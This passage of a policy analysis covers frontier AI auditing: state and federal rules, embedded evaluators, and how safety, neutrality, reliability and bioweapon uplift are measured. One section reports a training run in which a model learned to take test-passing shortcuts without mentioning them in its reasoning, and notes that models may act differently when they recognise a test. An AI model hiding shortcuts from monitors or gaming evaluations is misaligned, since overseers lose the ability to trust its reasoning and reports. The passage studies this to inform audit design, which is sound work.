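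Under the amendment, the attorney general also receives the redacted version, and so would start with a report the company had edited and might have to use legal powers to see the rest. An unfavorable audit still matters more in Illinois than in New York City. The Illinois law penalizes a developer that fails to follow its own framework, so an auditor who reports a serious departure has described a possible violation. Individuals have no right to sue, so the attorney general alone decides whether to seek a penalty.

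### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. It followed a series of reports that companies' models had broken into outside systems. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the text calls for "four layers of controls and auditing". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes them:

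- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls are working;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these and makes sure the company acts on them.

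The accord is not a law and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding". The accord mentions that the government might eventually turn its measures into laws or regulations.

Auditors are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). This makes the company's intentions the standard. If a company intends its model to refuse all requests for help with biological weapons and the model refuses 98% of them, the accord has no threshold for deciding whether the other 2% is a failure. The companies also promised to ensure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". That is easier to check because an auditor can look for unauthorized access in the records, but the company still defines what it intended.

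In December the companies agreed on the dates listed in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026 each company should form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have the board committee review their compliance by then. There is no deadline for finishing an audit.

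A company could therefore hire an auditor a month before it has the standards the auditor is supposed to apply. The gap would do little harm if the auditor spent January learning how the company works. Having the auditor help write the standards might make them easier to check, but the auditor would later be judging its own work. A more lasting problem is that each company writes its own minimum standards, so six audits might each use a different test. The accord commits the companies to meet regularly and develop common standards, which could eventually reduce the differences.

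The auditor's job also changed slightly between the two announcements. In September the auditor was to assess whether a company's controls were working. In December the White House said the auditor would "monitor model safety", according to a Reuters report carried by the Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The December wording suggests watching the models themselves rather than checking the company's controls. An auditor hired for one job might not have the access or skills for the other.

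A company that breaks its pledge might still face legal consequences. California's case against OpenAI rests partly on the claim that the company misled the public about its safety practices, and a company that advertised an independent audit it never got could face a similar accusation. Because the accusation would concern the false claim rather than the missing audit, a company that openly abandoned the accord would probably avoid it.

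### Evaluators inside the companies

Two of the companies that signed have gone further through contracts with outside organizations. In October, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own employees (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026). The two companies' terms differ from each other and from those of the Illinois audit.

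| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI | Illinois audits from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Broad, employee-like access | Agreed with each assessor | Compliance with the act and the company's framework |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can request delays | The company publishes the report within 30 days |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information | The company can redact for trade secrets, security and public safety |

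Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and have more limited rights to publish. The strongest terms therefore apply to one organization at one company.

These arrangements address some earlier complaints. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) reported that developers could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that used non-public information. The new agreements reduce developers' influence over publication, most clearly at Anthropic. OpenAI still has a say in scope and timing. The paper's many contributors included people from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so some of those who recommended deeper access now have it. Their organizations also have an interest in the practice spreading.

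Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison fits their access better than their authority. A bank examiner works for the government and applies published rules, and the bank can't send the examiner away. METR's staff are there because Anthropic agreed to have them, and they can't order changes. An embedded evaluator may notice problems that nobody thought to put in a framework, which an auditor who only checks whether a company kept its promises would miss. Without set criteria, though, the evaluator's report is closer to informed criticism than to a finding that a regulator could enforce.

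Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as both verifying a company's claims and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. They argue that auditors should be able to set the criteria instead of just accepting the company's. They also propose graded levels of assurance, so that readers know how strong a conclusion each audit can support. Illinois chose the narrower task of verifying claims, partly because the standards needed for the broader evaluation don't yet exist.

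### Whether evaluators should need a license

Several proposals would replace this mixture with a federal system. OpenAI published a plan in June that would write recent and pending state laws into federal law (Khan, 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). The plan appeared alongside a bipartisan draft bill, the Great American AI Act.

The sharpest argument about auditors concerns a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October 2026. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would need no license, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state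 laws. Anthropic said the override provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

Licensing evaluators would let the government exclude incompetent ones and remove those who gave false reports. Without it, a developer might satisfy the law by hiring the least thorough evaluator. Brundage and colleagues favor accreditation, along with a body to oversee the auditors, modeled on the one that supervises the auditors of US public companies. The objections to licensing are mostly practical. Few organizations can do this work, and a slow or strict licensing system could exclude small nonprofits while admitting large consulting firms with less technical knowledge. Officials could also favor evaluators with convenient opinions when granting licenses.

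Certified pollution auditors in Gujarat often filed false reports, which suggests that a license does not achieve much by itself. Anthropic's critics may be right that evaluators need some official check. But if the developer chooses the evaluator and the evaluator has only the developer's own framework to apply, a licensed evaluator would face the same pressures as the auditors Illinois will use, who need no license.

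## How safety and neutrality are measured in frontier models, and where measures disagree

An auditor of a frontier model, licensed or not, has to base conclusions on evaluations, so it matters what those evaluations measure. Critics often object that safety and neutrality have "no agreed definition", a phrase that covers three different problems:

- People disagree about the property itself, as they do about political neutrality.
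- People agree about the property, but reasonable ways of measuring it give different results, as happens with reliability.
- A measure works until someone trains a model to do well on it, and then the score improves while the property does not.

Better research can explain conflicting results and detect when a model games a test, but it can't settle what counts as neutral, because that depends on what people value.

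### Whether a test measures what it claims to

Safety, neutrality and reliability are what social scientists call constructs, abstract qualities that researchers can't observe directly and have to infer from things they can. Those inferences can be wrong. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the property it is said to measure.

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applied this idea to computer systems. One of its examples is software that picks US patients for extra care. The software's designers wanted to find the patients with the greatest needs, but it predicted costs instead. Black patients had less access to care, so they had cost less than white patients with similar needs and made up only 18% of the patients one such model selected. A model like this could predict costs very well and still measure need poorly.

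Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven aspects of construct validity. The right-hand column applies each to an invented example, a written biology exam that a developer uses to judge whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon.

| Aspect | Question | For the biology exam |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | Do stronger models usually score higher? |
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole property and nothing else? | What about the manual skills that a written exam leaves out? |
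| Convergent | Does it agree with other sound measures of the property? | Do the same models do well on other biology tests? |
| Discriminant | Does it accidentally measure something else? | Has the model simply memorized published questions? |
| Predictive | Does it predict related outcomes? | Do novices get further in a laboratory with a high-scoring model? |
| Hypothesis | Does it support what people have other reasons to expect? | Do scores fall if the developer removes biology from the training data? |
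| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Does a low score lead the developer to drop safeguards? |

Validity is always a matter of degree, so an auditor can't record it as a yes or no. A measure also has to be repeatable. Jacobs and Wallach cite a New York teacher who scored 6 out of 100 on an evaluation formula one year and 96 the next, though his teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much.

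Many AI benchmarks, standard sets of questions or tasks researchers use to compare models, come with little evidence that they measure what they claim to. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Of these, 78.2% defined what they measured, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, including definitions of "harmlessness". That leaves about 41% of the benchmarks with a widely accepted definition (0.782 × 0.522). Only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence that their benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

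Two reviewers who assessed the same article agreed only moderately in their judgments. The review also covered published academic benchmarks up to 2024, so a developer's private safety tests could be better or worse. Even so, an auditor who relies on a published benchmark shouldn't assume that somebody has checked its validity.

Researchers can do some of this checking with statistics. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that if several benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, their scores should show some agreement. This works when people already agree on roughly what they are measuring, but it is much less useful for political neutrality.

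### Neutrality, where people dispute the property

President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, set two conditions for the language models that federal agencies buy. A model must be "truth-seeking", which includes answering factual questions truthfully and acknowledging uncertainty. It must also be ideologically neutral. Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into its answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

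The order left the details to the White House budget office, whose director, Russell Vought (2025), told agencies in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* to write both principles into their contracts. Agencies must ask each vendor for an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. An agency that wants more can ask for the vendor's own bias results and the method behind them.

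The memo does not prescribe a test, set a threshold or require an outside auditor. But an agency can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a breach, so the vendor could lose business over a property with no prescribed measure. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

Agencies can fill in some of the details themselves. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting staff, calls for bias-testing plans from vendors and for independent tests. One suggested test compares a model's answers to pairs of prompts, but the main guidance does not specify how much the answers may differ. The letter also defines bias as "systematic prejudice or unfairness in AI outcomes", which could refer to race or politics, so a vendor could test for racial bias when the department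 expected a test for political bias.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI measure political bias

Two of the largest developers had published their own measures before the memo appeared. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. One request in a pair might ask for an argument that a health care law works, and the other for an argument that it doesn't. An AI grader judges whether the model helped equally with both, whether it acknowledged opposing views, and whether it refused.

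OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) used about 500 prompts on 100 topics, written from different political positions and with varying amounts of emotion. An AI grader checked each answer for five faults: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying the user's political stance, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully than the other, and refusing without a good reason.

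The two methods can give different results for the same model. Suppose a model writes equally good essays for and against gun control on request, but answers "I think so" when someone asks whether gun laws should be stricter. It would do well on Anthropic's paired prompts, which are used to compare how the model treats requests from each side, but OpenAI's grader would count the stated opinion as bias.

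The companies' published results are also hard to compare. In Anthropic's test of several companies' models, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89% for even-handedness, Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%. OpenAI estimated that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed any sign of political bias. Both companies' results could be right, because Anthropic used only political requests and OpenAI's estimate covered all of ChatGPT's traffic. If one answer in 1,000 concerned politics, an overall bias rate of 0.01% could mean a rate of 10% on political questions.

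These figures describe models from 2025, but the problem of comparing them remains, because each company designed its own test and used its own model as the main grader. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025) addresses the need to check whether AI graders are themselves valid measures.

### Why complete neutrality may be impossible

If *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) is right, no choice of test would fully solve the problem. The paper argues that the political spectrum has no neutral point, since a moderate view is also a political position. Staying silent isn't neutral either, because inaction tends to favor whichever side is already stronger. Even the ideal of neutrality rests on particular values, such as tolerance.

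Judging whether someone has been neutral is also difficult. Judging by consequences requires predictions that nobody can make with confidence, and judging by intent requires knowing what the person was thinking. The federal rule depends on intent, because it bans judgments that developers encode "intentionally". A regulator could find evidence of intent in a company's training instructions or internal messages, but testing the model's answers would not be enough to prove it.

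Fisher and colleagues also give technical reasons, including biased training data and the randomness of models' answers. A model could be neutral on average and still give a particular user a slanted answer. These reasons are weaker because they show only that neutrality is hard to achieve with current methods, not that it is impossible in principle.

The paper's practical proposal is to aim for an approximation. It describes eight, which would lead to quite different behavior if a user asked whether 16-year-olds should be able to vote:

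| Approximation | What would happen |
|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer |
| Avoidance | The model gives the current voting age and leaves it there |
| Reasonable pluralism | The model sets out the reasonable views |
| Output transparency | The model gives a slanted answer and labels it as slanted |
| Uniform neutrality | Every user gets much the same answer |
| Reflective neutrality | Each user gets an answer that reflects their own politics |
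| System transparency | The developer discloses the model's political leanings |
| Neutrality through diversity | Users can choose among models with different leanings |

All eight approaches have drawbacks. Refusal can keep useful information from people, and reasonable pluralism requires someone to decide which views are reasonable. Users may like a model that reflects their politics, but it could reinforce their biases. The federal rule allows several of these approaches, especially those that disclose a slant, because it exempts judgments that users can readily see.

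Fisher and colleagues then tested models that have since been replaced, and their results show how a verdict can depend on the way a disputed concept is defined. The researchers had chosen a preferred response for each type of question, and they wanted direct answers to 48 questions based on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead presented several viewpoints in 68.8% of its answers and avoided the question in another 16.7%. The researchers considered this too cautious, but someone who wants AI to stay out of arguments about rights could count the same answers as a success. The researchers call their preferred responses subjective. They also used an AI model to label the answers, and a human check of a small sample found only 75% agreement.

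One proposal is to give each model a "Political Nutrition Label" describing its leanings on several dimensions, such as economic and social issues, instead of a single score. The proposal leaves open what the label should include and who should decide. An agency could also write one of the eight approximations of neutrality into a contract. The vendor would then have something to test, but the agency would have taken a side in the dispute about what neutrality means.

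### Reliability, where the measure changes the score

People largely agree that a reliable model gives correct answers consistently, but a test can give most of its weight to either correctness or consistency. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, built from questions that at least one model had gotten wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The same five averaged 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

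The size of such a gap depends on how a model's mistakes are distributed across questions. A model with an independent 97% chance of being right on each try at any question would get all five tries right on only about 86% of questions (0.97⁵). A model that always answered the same 97% of questions correctly and always failed the rest would score 97% whether it was measured on single tries or on all five.

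Someone who asks a single question cares mostly about the single-try score, while a company that has a model process thousands of similar forms needs consistency. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and don't show its worst. If a law required models to be "90% reliable" without specifying a measure, the best models would pass if scored on single tries but, on average, fail if scored on consistency.

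Results also depend on the choice of questions. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers on this exam, so a text-only reliability test would have missed most of them.

### Help with biological weapons

Whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon is also a reasonably clear question, but nobody can safely test it directly, so researchers have to use substitute tests, which can give conflicting results. By 2025, leading models outperformed experts on some written biology benchmarks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models also helped novices with practical work in a laboratory.

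Researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned about half to use AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet. The others had only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without human guidance on tasks that test relevant laboratory skills. The models ran without some of their usual safety filters.

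| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core set of tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell culture task, among regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The groups did not differ significantly on the main outcome, completing the core set. The only statistically significant difference in the table was among regular attenders. But participants with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. A later analysis that combined the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

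Someone could accurately report from this trial either that AI made no significant difference or that it probably helped modestly. Because only nine people completed the core set, the uncertainty range for the main outcome is wide, from AI reducing the chance of success by about three-quarters to increasing it more than two and a half times. If a law set its threshold at doubling a novice's chance of success, this trial could not show whether mid-2025 models had crossed it.

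Written benchmarks leave out much of what made the work difficult, including manual skill. Participants also struggled to get accurate answers from the models on the more technical parts. Both groups said YouTube was their most helpful resource, and AI users became less convinced during the study that the models were helping.

Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) treats the model as having reached the company's lower threshold, which covers help with chemical or biological weapons that are not novel. In November, the company judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that tests for such thresholds would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. In its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), Google bases its own judgment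 on evidence that includes written tests, outside testing and checks for deliberate underperformance.

Anthropic's decision on Opus 5.5 is consistent with the trial. The model is more than a year newer than those the participants used, and a developer also has to consider people who are not complete novices. The standard of proof can also differ. Researchers run a trial to look for evidence that a model helps, whereas a cautious developer may add safeguards because it cannot rule out that the model does, as OpenAI did for cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex. When the evidence is thin, a model can show no significant effect in a trial and still cross a precautionary threshold. An auditor would need to know which standard of proof applied before judging whether the developer's decision was right.

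### When training defeats the measure

A measure can stop working once a developer trains a model on it. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of shortcuts, such as a plan to pass a test without doing the task properly. As Dragan and Popa describe in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), Google accidentally penalized reasoning about shortcuts during a training run. The model then wrote about shortcuts less often but did not take fewer of them.

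Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's safety report. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent during the run, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

If the signs in the solutions are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, the figures changed roughly as follows:

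| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

The number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled. The number of shortcuts the model mentioned fell by only about 10%, while its use of related words fell by 61%, perhaps because it discussed the shortcuts more briefly or in vaguer terms. Someone who monitored only those words would have reported a big improvement even though the problem had grown worse.

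In a comparable run where the penalty did not apply to the written reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change, though both results come from limited experiments and the penalized run was not part of any released model. Google cites the episode to explain why it avoids penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning.

Other weaknesses can go unnoticed until someone invents a test for them. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning than any model current in October 2026. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark for that ability did not yet exist. Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test.

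A model's written reasoning can become misleading about what the model did. Tuning hiring software to reach an impact ratio of 0.8 is a milder version of this problem, because the ratio still reflects whom the tool selected.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors protect their criteria against gaming and state the conditions under which each finding holds. A finding would lapse automatically if any of those conditions stopped being true. For example, an auditor who relied on a model's written reasoning could state that the finding holds only if the developer does not penalize that reasoning in training. Checking that condition would require access to training records, because the model's answers alone might not show whether the developer had met it.

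### How far the fairness theorems carry over

The theorems about hiring tools prove that certain exact measures of fairness conflict when groups have different base rates. No such proof applies to most disagreements between measures of frontier models. For example, the share of questions a model gets right on every one of several tries can't exceed the share it gets right on a single try, but a good enough model could score close to 100% on both. Developers can therefore narrow that gap by improving the model, without anyone having to choose between the measures.

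Better experiments could also narrow the disagreement about biology. Hong and colleagues found a 6.6% success rate without AI. By a standard formula, a trial with about 250 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. Such a trial would be more than three times the size of theirs, which would be expensive but possible. Delay may be a greater problem, because they tested models from mid-2025 and published in February 2026. By the time a larger trial was published, most people could have stopped using the models it tested.

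There is also no proof that a measure must fail when developers optimize for it. A developer can keep some measures out of training and check a model's solutions as well as its reasoning. It may still end up selecting models that do well on those checks, which could make those checks unreliable too, but this depends on how it trains and tests its models.

Political neutrality is the case most like the fairness theorems, because a model can't give all users much the same answer and also reflect each user's politics unless the users largely agree. The two federal principles can also conflict if someone measures neutrality by how often a model corrects each side. Suppose each party's supporters ask 100 questions in total, and 30 from one side and 10 from the other rest on a false claim. A perfectly truthful model would correct the first side three times as often. To equalize the rates, it would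 have to let 20 false claims stand or wrongly dispute 20 true ones.

The same arithmetic gives an accurate hiring tool a low impact ratio when one group has fewer qualified applicants. Better science would not remove the conflict, because the model in the example already makes no mistakes. A test designer could avoid the conflict by using only pairs of questions with equally sound premises, but someone would have to decide which premises are equally sound, and the two sides may disagree about that.

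Jacobs and Wallach also see the COMPAS dispute as one about values, even though both sides argued in statistics. They want people to debate openly which values a measure should serve, because the mathematics hides that choice from the people the system will affect most.

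## Ways to write an audit requirement that can be checked

Although requiring companies to hire an auditor can't settle a dispute about values, a legislature can decide who supplies the missing criteria and require them to show what they chose. It has four main ways to do this, and one law can combine several of them.

| Source of the criteria | Real case | Failure it cures | Failure it risks |
|---|---|---|---|
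| A numerical test fixed by the state | China's standard for generative AI | Arguments over which measure to use | Companies train their models to pass the test |
| A standards body or an overseer of auditors | EU harmonised standards; the US overseer of accountants | Auditors who apply different criteria | Delay, and influence by the companies concerned |
| The developer's own specific claims | Outside testing of frontier models | Wording too vague for anyone to check | Claims so weak that anyone could meet them |
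| Several measures side by side | New York's published tables, in part | A flattering choice of measure | Many numbers and no verdict |

### A numerical test fixed by the state

China has defined much of "safety" in numerical terms. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) is a national standard for services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public. It took effect on 1 November 2025, after a technical document in February 2024 and a draft that May. The standard is recommended, but it is meant to support the registration and testing of services that can shape public opinion.

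The standard lists 31 risks, including incitement of separatism, gender discrimination and the disclosure of trade secrets. An appendix sets out how to test a model for them:

1. The assessor, which can be the company itself, builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions and updates it every month. The bank needs at least 50 questions on each of the 17 risks that concern political content or discrimination, and at least 20 on each of the other 14.
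2. People check the model's answers to at least 1,000 questions drawn at random. At least 90% of the answers must contain none of the 31 risks. Software then checks another 1,000 or more against the same limit.
3. The assessor also builds a bank of at least 500 questions the model should refuse and another of at least 500 it should answer. In samples of at least 300 from each, the model must refuse at least 95% of the first kind and no more than 5% of the second.

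The paired refusal tests are well designed, because a model that refused everything would pass one and fail the other. The 90% limit also makes a breach fairly easy to prove. An official who doubts a result can draw another 1,000 questions, and chance matters only if the model's true rate of acceptable answers is close to 90%. A model that answers acceptably 88% of the time would have about a 3% chance of passing.

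However, the limit applies to all the risks together. A bank of 2,000 questions may contain only 50 on gender discrimination, so a model could give discriminatory answers to all 50, answer the rest well and still score 97.5%.

The scores also depend on the assessor's judgment. The assessor writes the rules for recognizing risks such as "harming the national image" and violating business ethics, so two assessors could mark the same answers differently. The list of risks has no separate entry for helping to make weapons or for escaping human control, which are central to the US and European rules on frontier models. If a government defines safety by decree, a high score shows only that a model meets that government's definition.

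The standard suggests that companies use a bank of risky questions to improve a model during training and then test it again, which could well make the model safer. But the rules for the final assessment don't require new questions, so a high score might be partly due to the model having learned the questions.

Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft the standard. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated it, says it is unclear whether officials can enforce the stricter measures while Chinese companies are competing fiercely and updating their models quickly.

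### Standards bodies and overseers of auditors

The EU's AI Act states general duties and leaves the detail to standards bodies. If a company follows a "harmonised standard", officials presume that it meets the matching duty (a "presumption of conformity"). The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write these standards. The European Commission checks each one against the act before giving it legal effect, according to its *General FAQ*.

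This arrangement lets specialists revise criteria without a new law, and every auditor can work from the same document. But the standards have been late. The Commission requested those for high-risk systems, a category that includes hiring software, in May 2023, and CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, cites the missing standards as one reason the EU postponed its rules for these systems. Most of those rules will now apply from December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2028.

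Only one of the standards had taken legal effect by late October 2026, on 14 October according to Digital Policy Alert. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that this standard covers quality management, or how a company organizes and maintains its own procedures. The standard doesn't specify how much bias is too much. Committees may find it easier to agree on good management than on how a model should behave.

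Standards for general-purpose models are further behind, because the Commission hasn't yet asked anyone to write them. It points developers to the voluntary code of practice instead, but following the code does not create a presumption of conformity.

Adam Leon Smith's newsletter on AI standards gives two reasons for the delays. The committee is unusually large and has to reach consensus, and the EU has asked for standards in areas with no established practice to write down. More staff or a firmer deadline might help with the first problem, but not the second.

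Critics also object to the committee's membership. *Bias baked in* (2025), by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, argues that technology companies are writing the rules for their own products. Euronews (2025) reported that the group counted 78 of the 143 members as representing companies or consultancies, and 9% as representing civil society groups. The imbalance doesn't prove that the standards will be weak, since companies employ many of the people who understand these systems, but it is a good reason to publish drafts and record who proposed what. On 27 November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more open (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

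Another safeguard in accounting is oversight of the auditors. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 to set standards for the auditors of US public companies, inspect their work and discipline them when necessary. *Auditing Work* proposes an equivalent for algorithm auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit version that could revoke an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need final approval from the government.

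An AI version of the PCAOB would still need someone else to define safety. The PCAOB oversees the auditors who check US companies' financial reports, while a separate board writes the rules for those reports. Similarly, an AI overseer could discipline an auditor who gave imaginary job applicants random scores, but someone else would have to decide what impact ratio is acceptable. The overseer would also have to recruit from a small field in which many experts have worked for the companies concerned.

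### Specific claims and four levels of assurance

An auditor can check a claim such as "we gave the released version 40 hacking tasks and it completed none of them" without defining "safe". The auditor can inspect the records, confirm that the company tested the released version, and repeat some of the tasks.

Such a check can be superficial or very thorough, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). A level describes how confident a reader can be in the auditor's conclusion, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

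| Level | Time and access | What an auditor can catch | What an auditor can miss | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; can query several versions of a model and see a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice | Feasible, with pilots already done |
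| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the model's workings, internal records and staff interviews | Careless practices and cherry-picked test results | Problems in systems the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to every model and to records of computing use | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027 |
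| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; unannounced inspections and checks on hardware | Deliberate deception, even about fairly small training runs | Entirely new ways of evading detection | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They gave dates for both, assuming that large investments would begin soon. METR's employee-like access at Anthropic goes well beyond what AAL-1 requires, but AAL-3 would also require several accredited auditors paid by someone other than the developer.

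The levels would be useful in a statute, because a three-week test by people who took most of the company's statements on trust might satisfy a law that requires only "an audit". Requiring AAL-2 would at least oblige the auditor to reproduce a sample of the company's own tests.

A high level of assurance doesn't make a weak claim stronger. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by listing the subjects a developer must make claims about and requiring each claim to include a measure, a threshold and a date. The developer still chooses the threshold, so this method works best when a regulator can reject one that is too lenient.

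### Several measures, with uncertainty and reasons

A law can also require companies to publish several measures, each with its range of uncertainty, and to explain which one they relied on. The range can matter as much as the choice of measure. For the hiring tool in the earlier example, which selected 50 of 100 people from group A and 20 of 100 from group B, standard formulas give these ranges:

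| Measure | Result | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Precision in group A | 0.80 | 0.67 to 0.89 |
| Precision in group B | 0.80 | 0.58 to 0.92 |
| Impact ratio | 0.40 | 0.26 to 0.62 |

The vendor could truthfully advertise equal precision in the two groups. A reader who saw the whole table would learn that this equality could easily be due to chance and that the impact ratio is below 0.8 throughout its range.

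Existing rules do only part of this. New York City's tables all use the same kind of ratio, while the Chinese standard's paired refusal tests measure two opposite faults. Neither the city nor the standard requires a range or reasons.

The main weakness is that an audit may report many numbers without an overall verdict, so a company can quote whichever number it likes. A law can address this by naming one measure that triggers a duty and treating the rest as context.

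In the US, requiring a company to explain why it considers its tool fair is legally risky, because a court could treat the explanation as a compelled opinion. It would be safer to require the company to state which fairness measure it used when it decided to release or buy the tool, because that is a matter of fact.

### Provisions that help under any definition

Some of the worst problems in New York were not caused by the city's definition of bias. The following provisions would help with audits of bias, safety or neutrality, though few have been properly tested.

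| Provision | Problem it addresses | Tested? |
|---|---|---|
| A signed statement from firms that consider themselves exempt | Nobody can interpret a missing report | No |
| A public register of covered firms and their audits | Nobody can find the reports | Partly, in the EU |
| Permanent copies of old reports | Companies overwrite or remove results | Only by researchers, who made their own archive |
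| A count of missing data and of the outcomes for those people | Results look more certain than they are | Partly; New York requires the count but not the outcomes |
| Auditors whom the audited firm neither chooses nor pays | Auditors go easy on clients | Yes, for pollution in Gujarat |
| A legal right of access | Vendors and developers withhold data | Not yet; Illinois audits start in 2028 |
| Protection for honest disclosure | Firms bury bad results | No |
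| A stated consequence | A bad result changes nothing | Partly, in Gujarat |

The signed statement would let a regulator investigate null compliance. Suppose every employer in the city with more than 100 staff had to file either an audit or a one-page statement that it uses no covered tool. An employer that uses software to score applicants would name the software in the statement and explain how much weight the score carries. An employer that filed nothing would be in breach whatever software it used. This works only if outsiders can tell who has to file, so the duty in this example depends on the number of staff. An employer could still lie in its statement, but there would be a written record of what it claimed.

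Experience in Europe suggests that an audit requirement is much easier to check when there is a list of covered firms. The European Commission designates the platforms that must have audits under the Digital Services Act, and a single reviewer read all 19 first-round reports. In New York, Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching and found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500.

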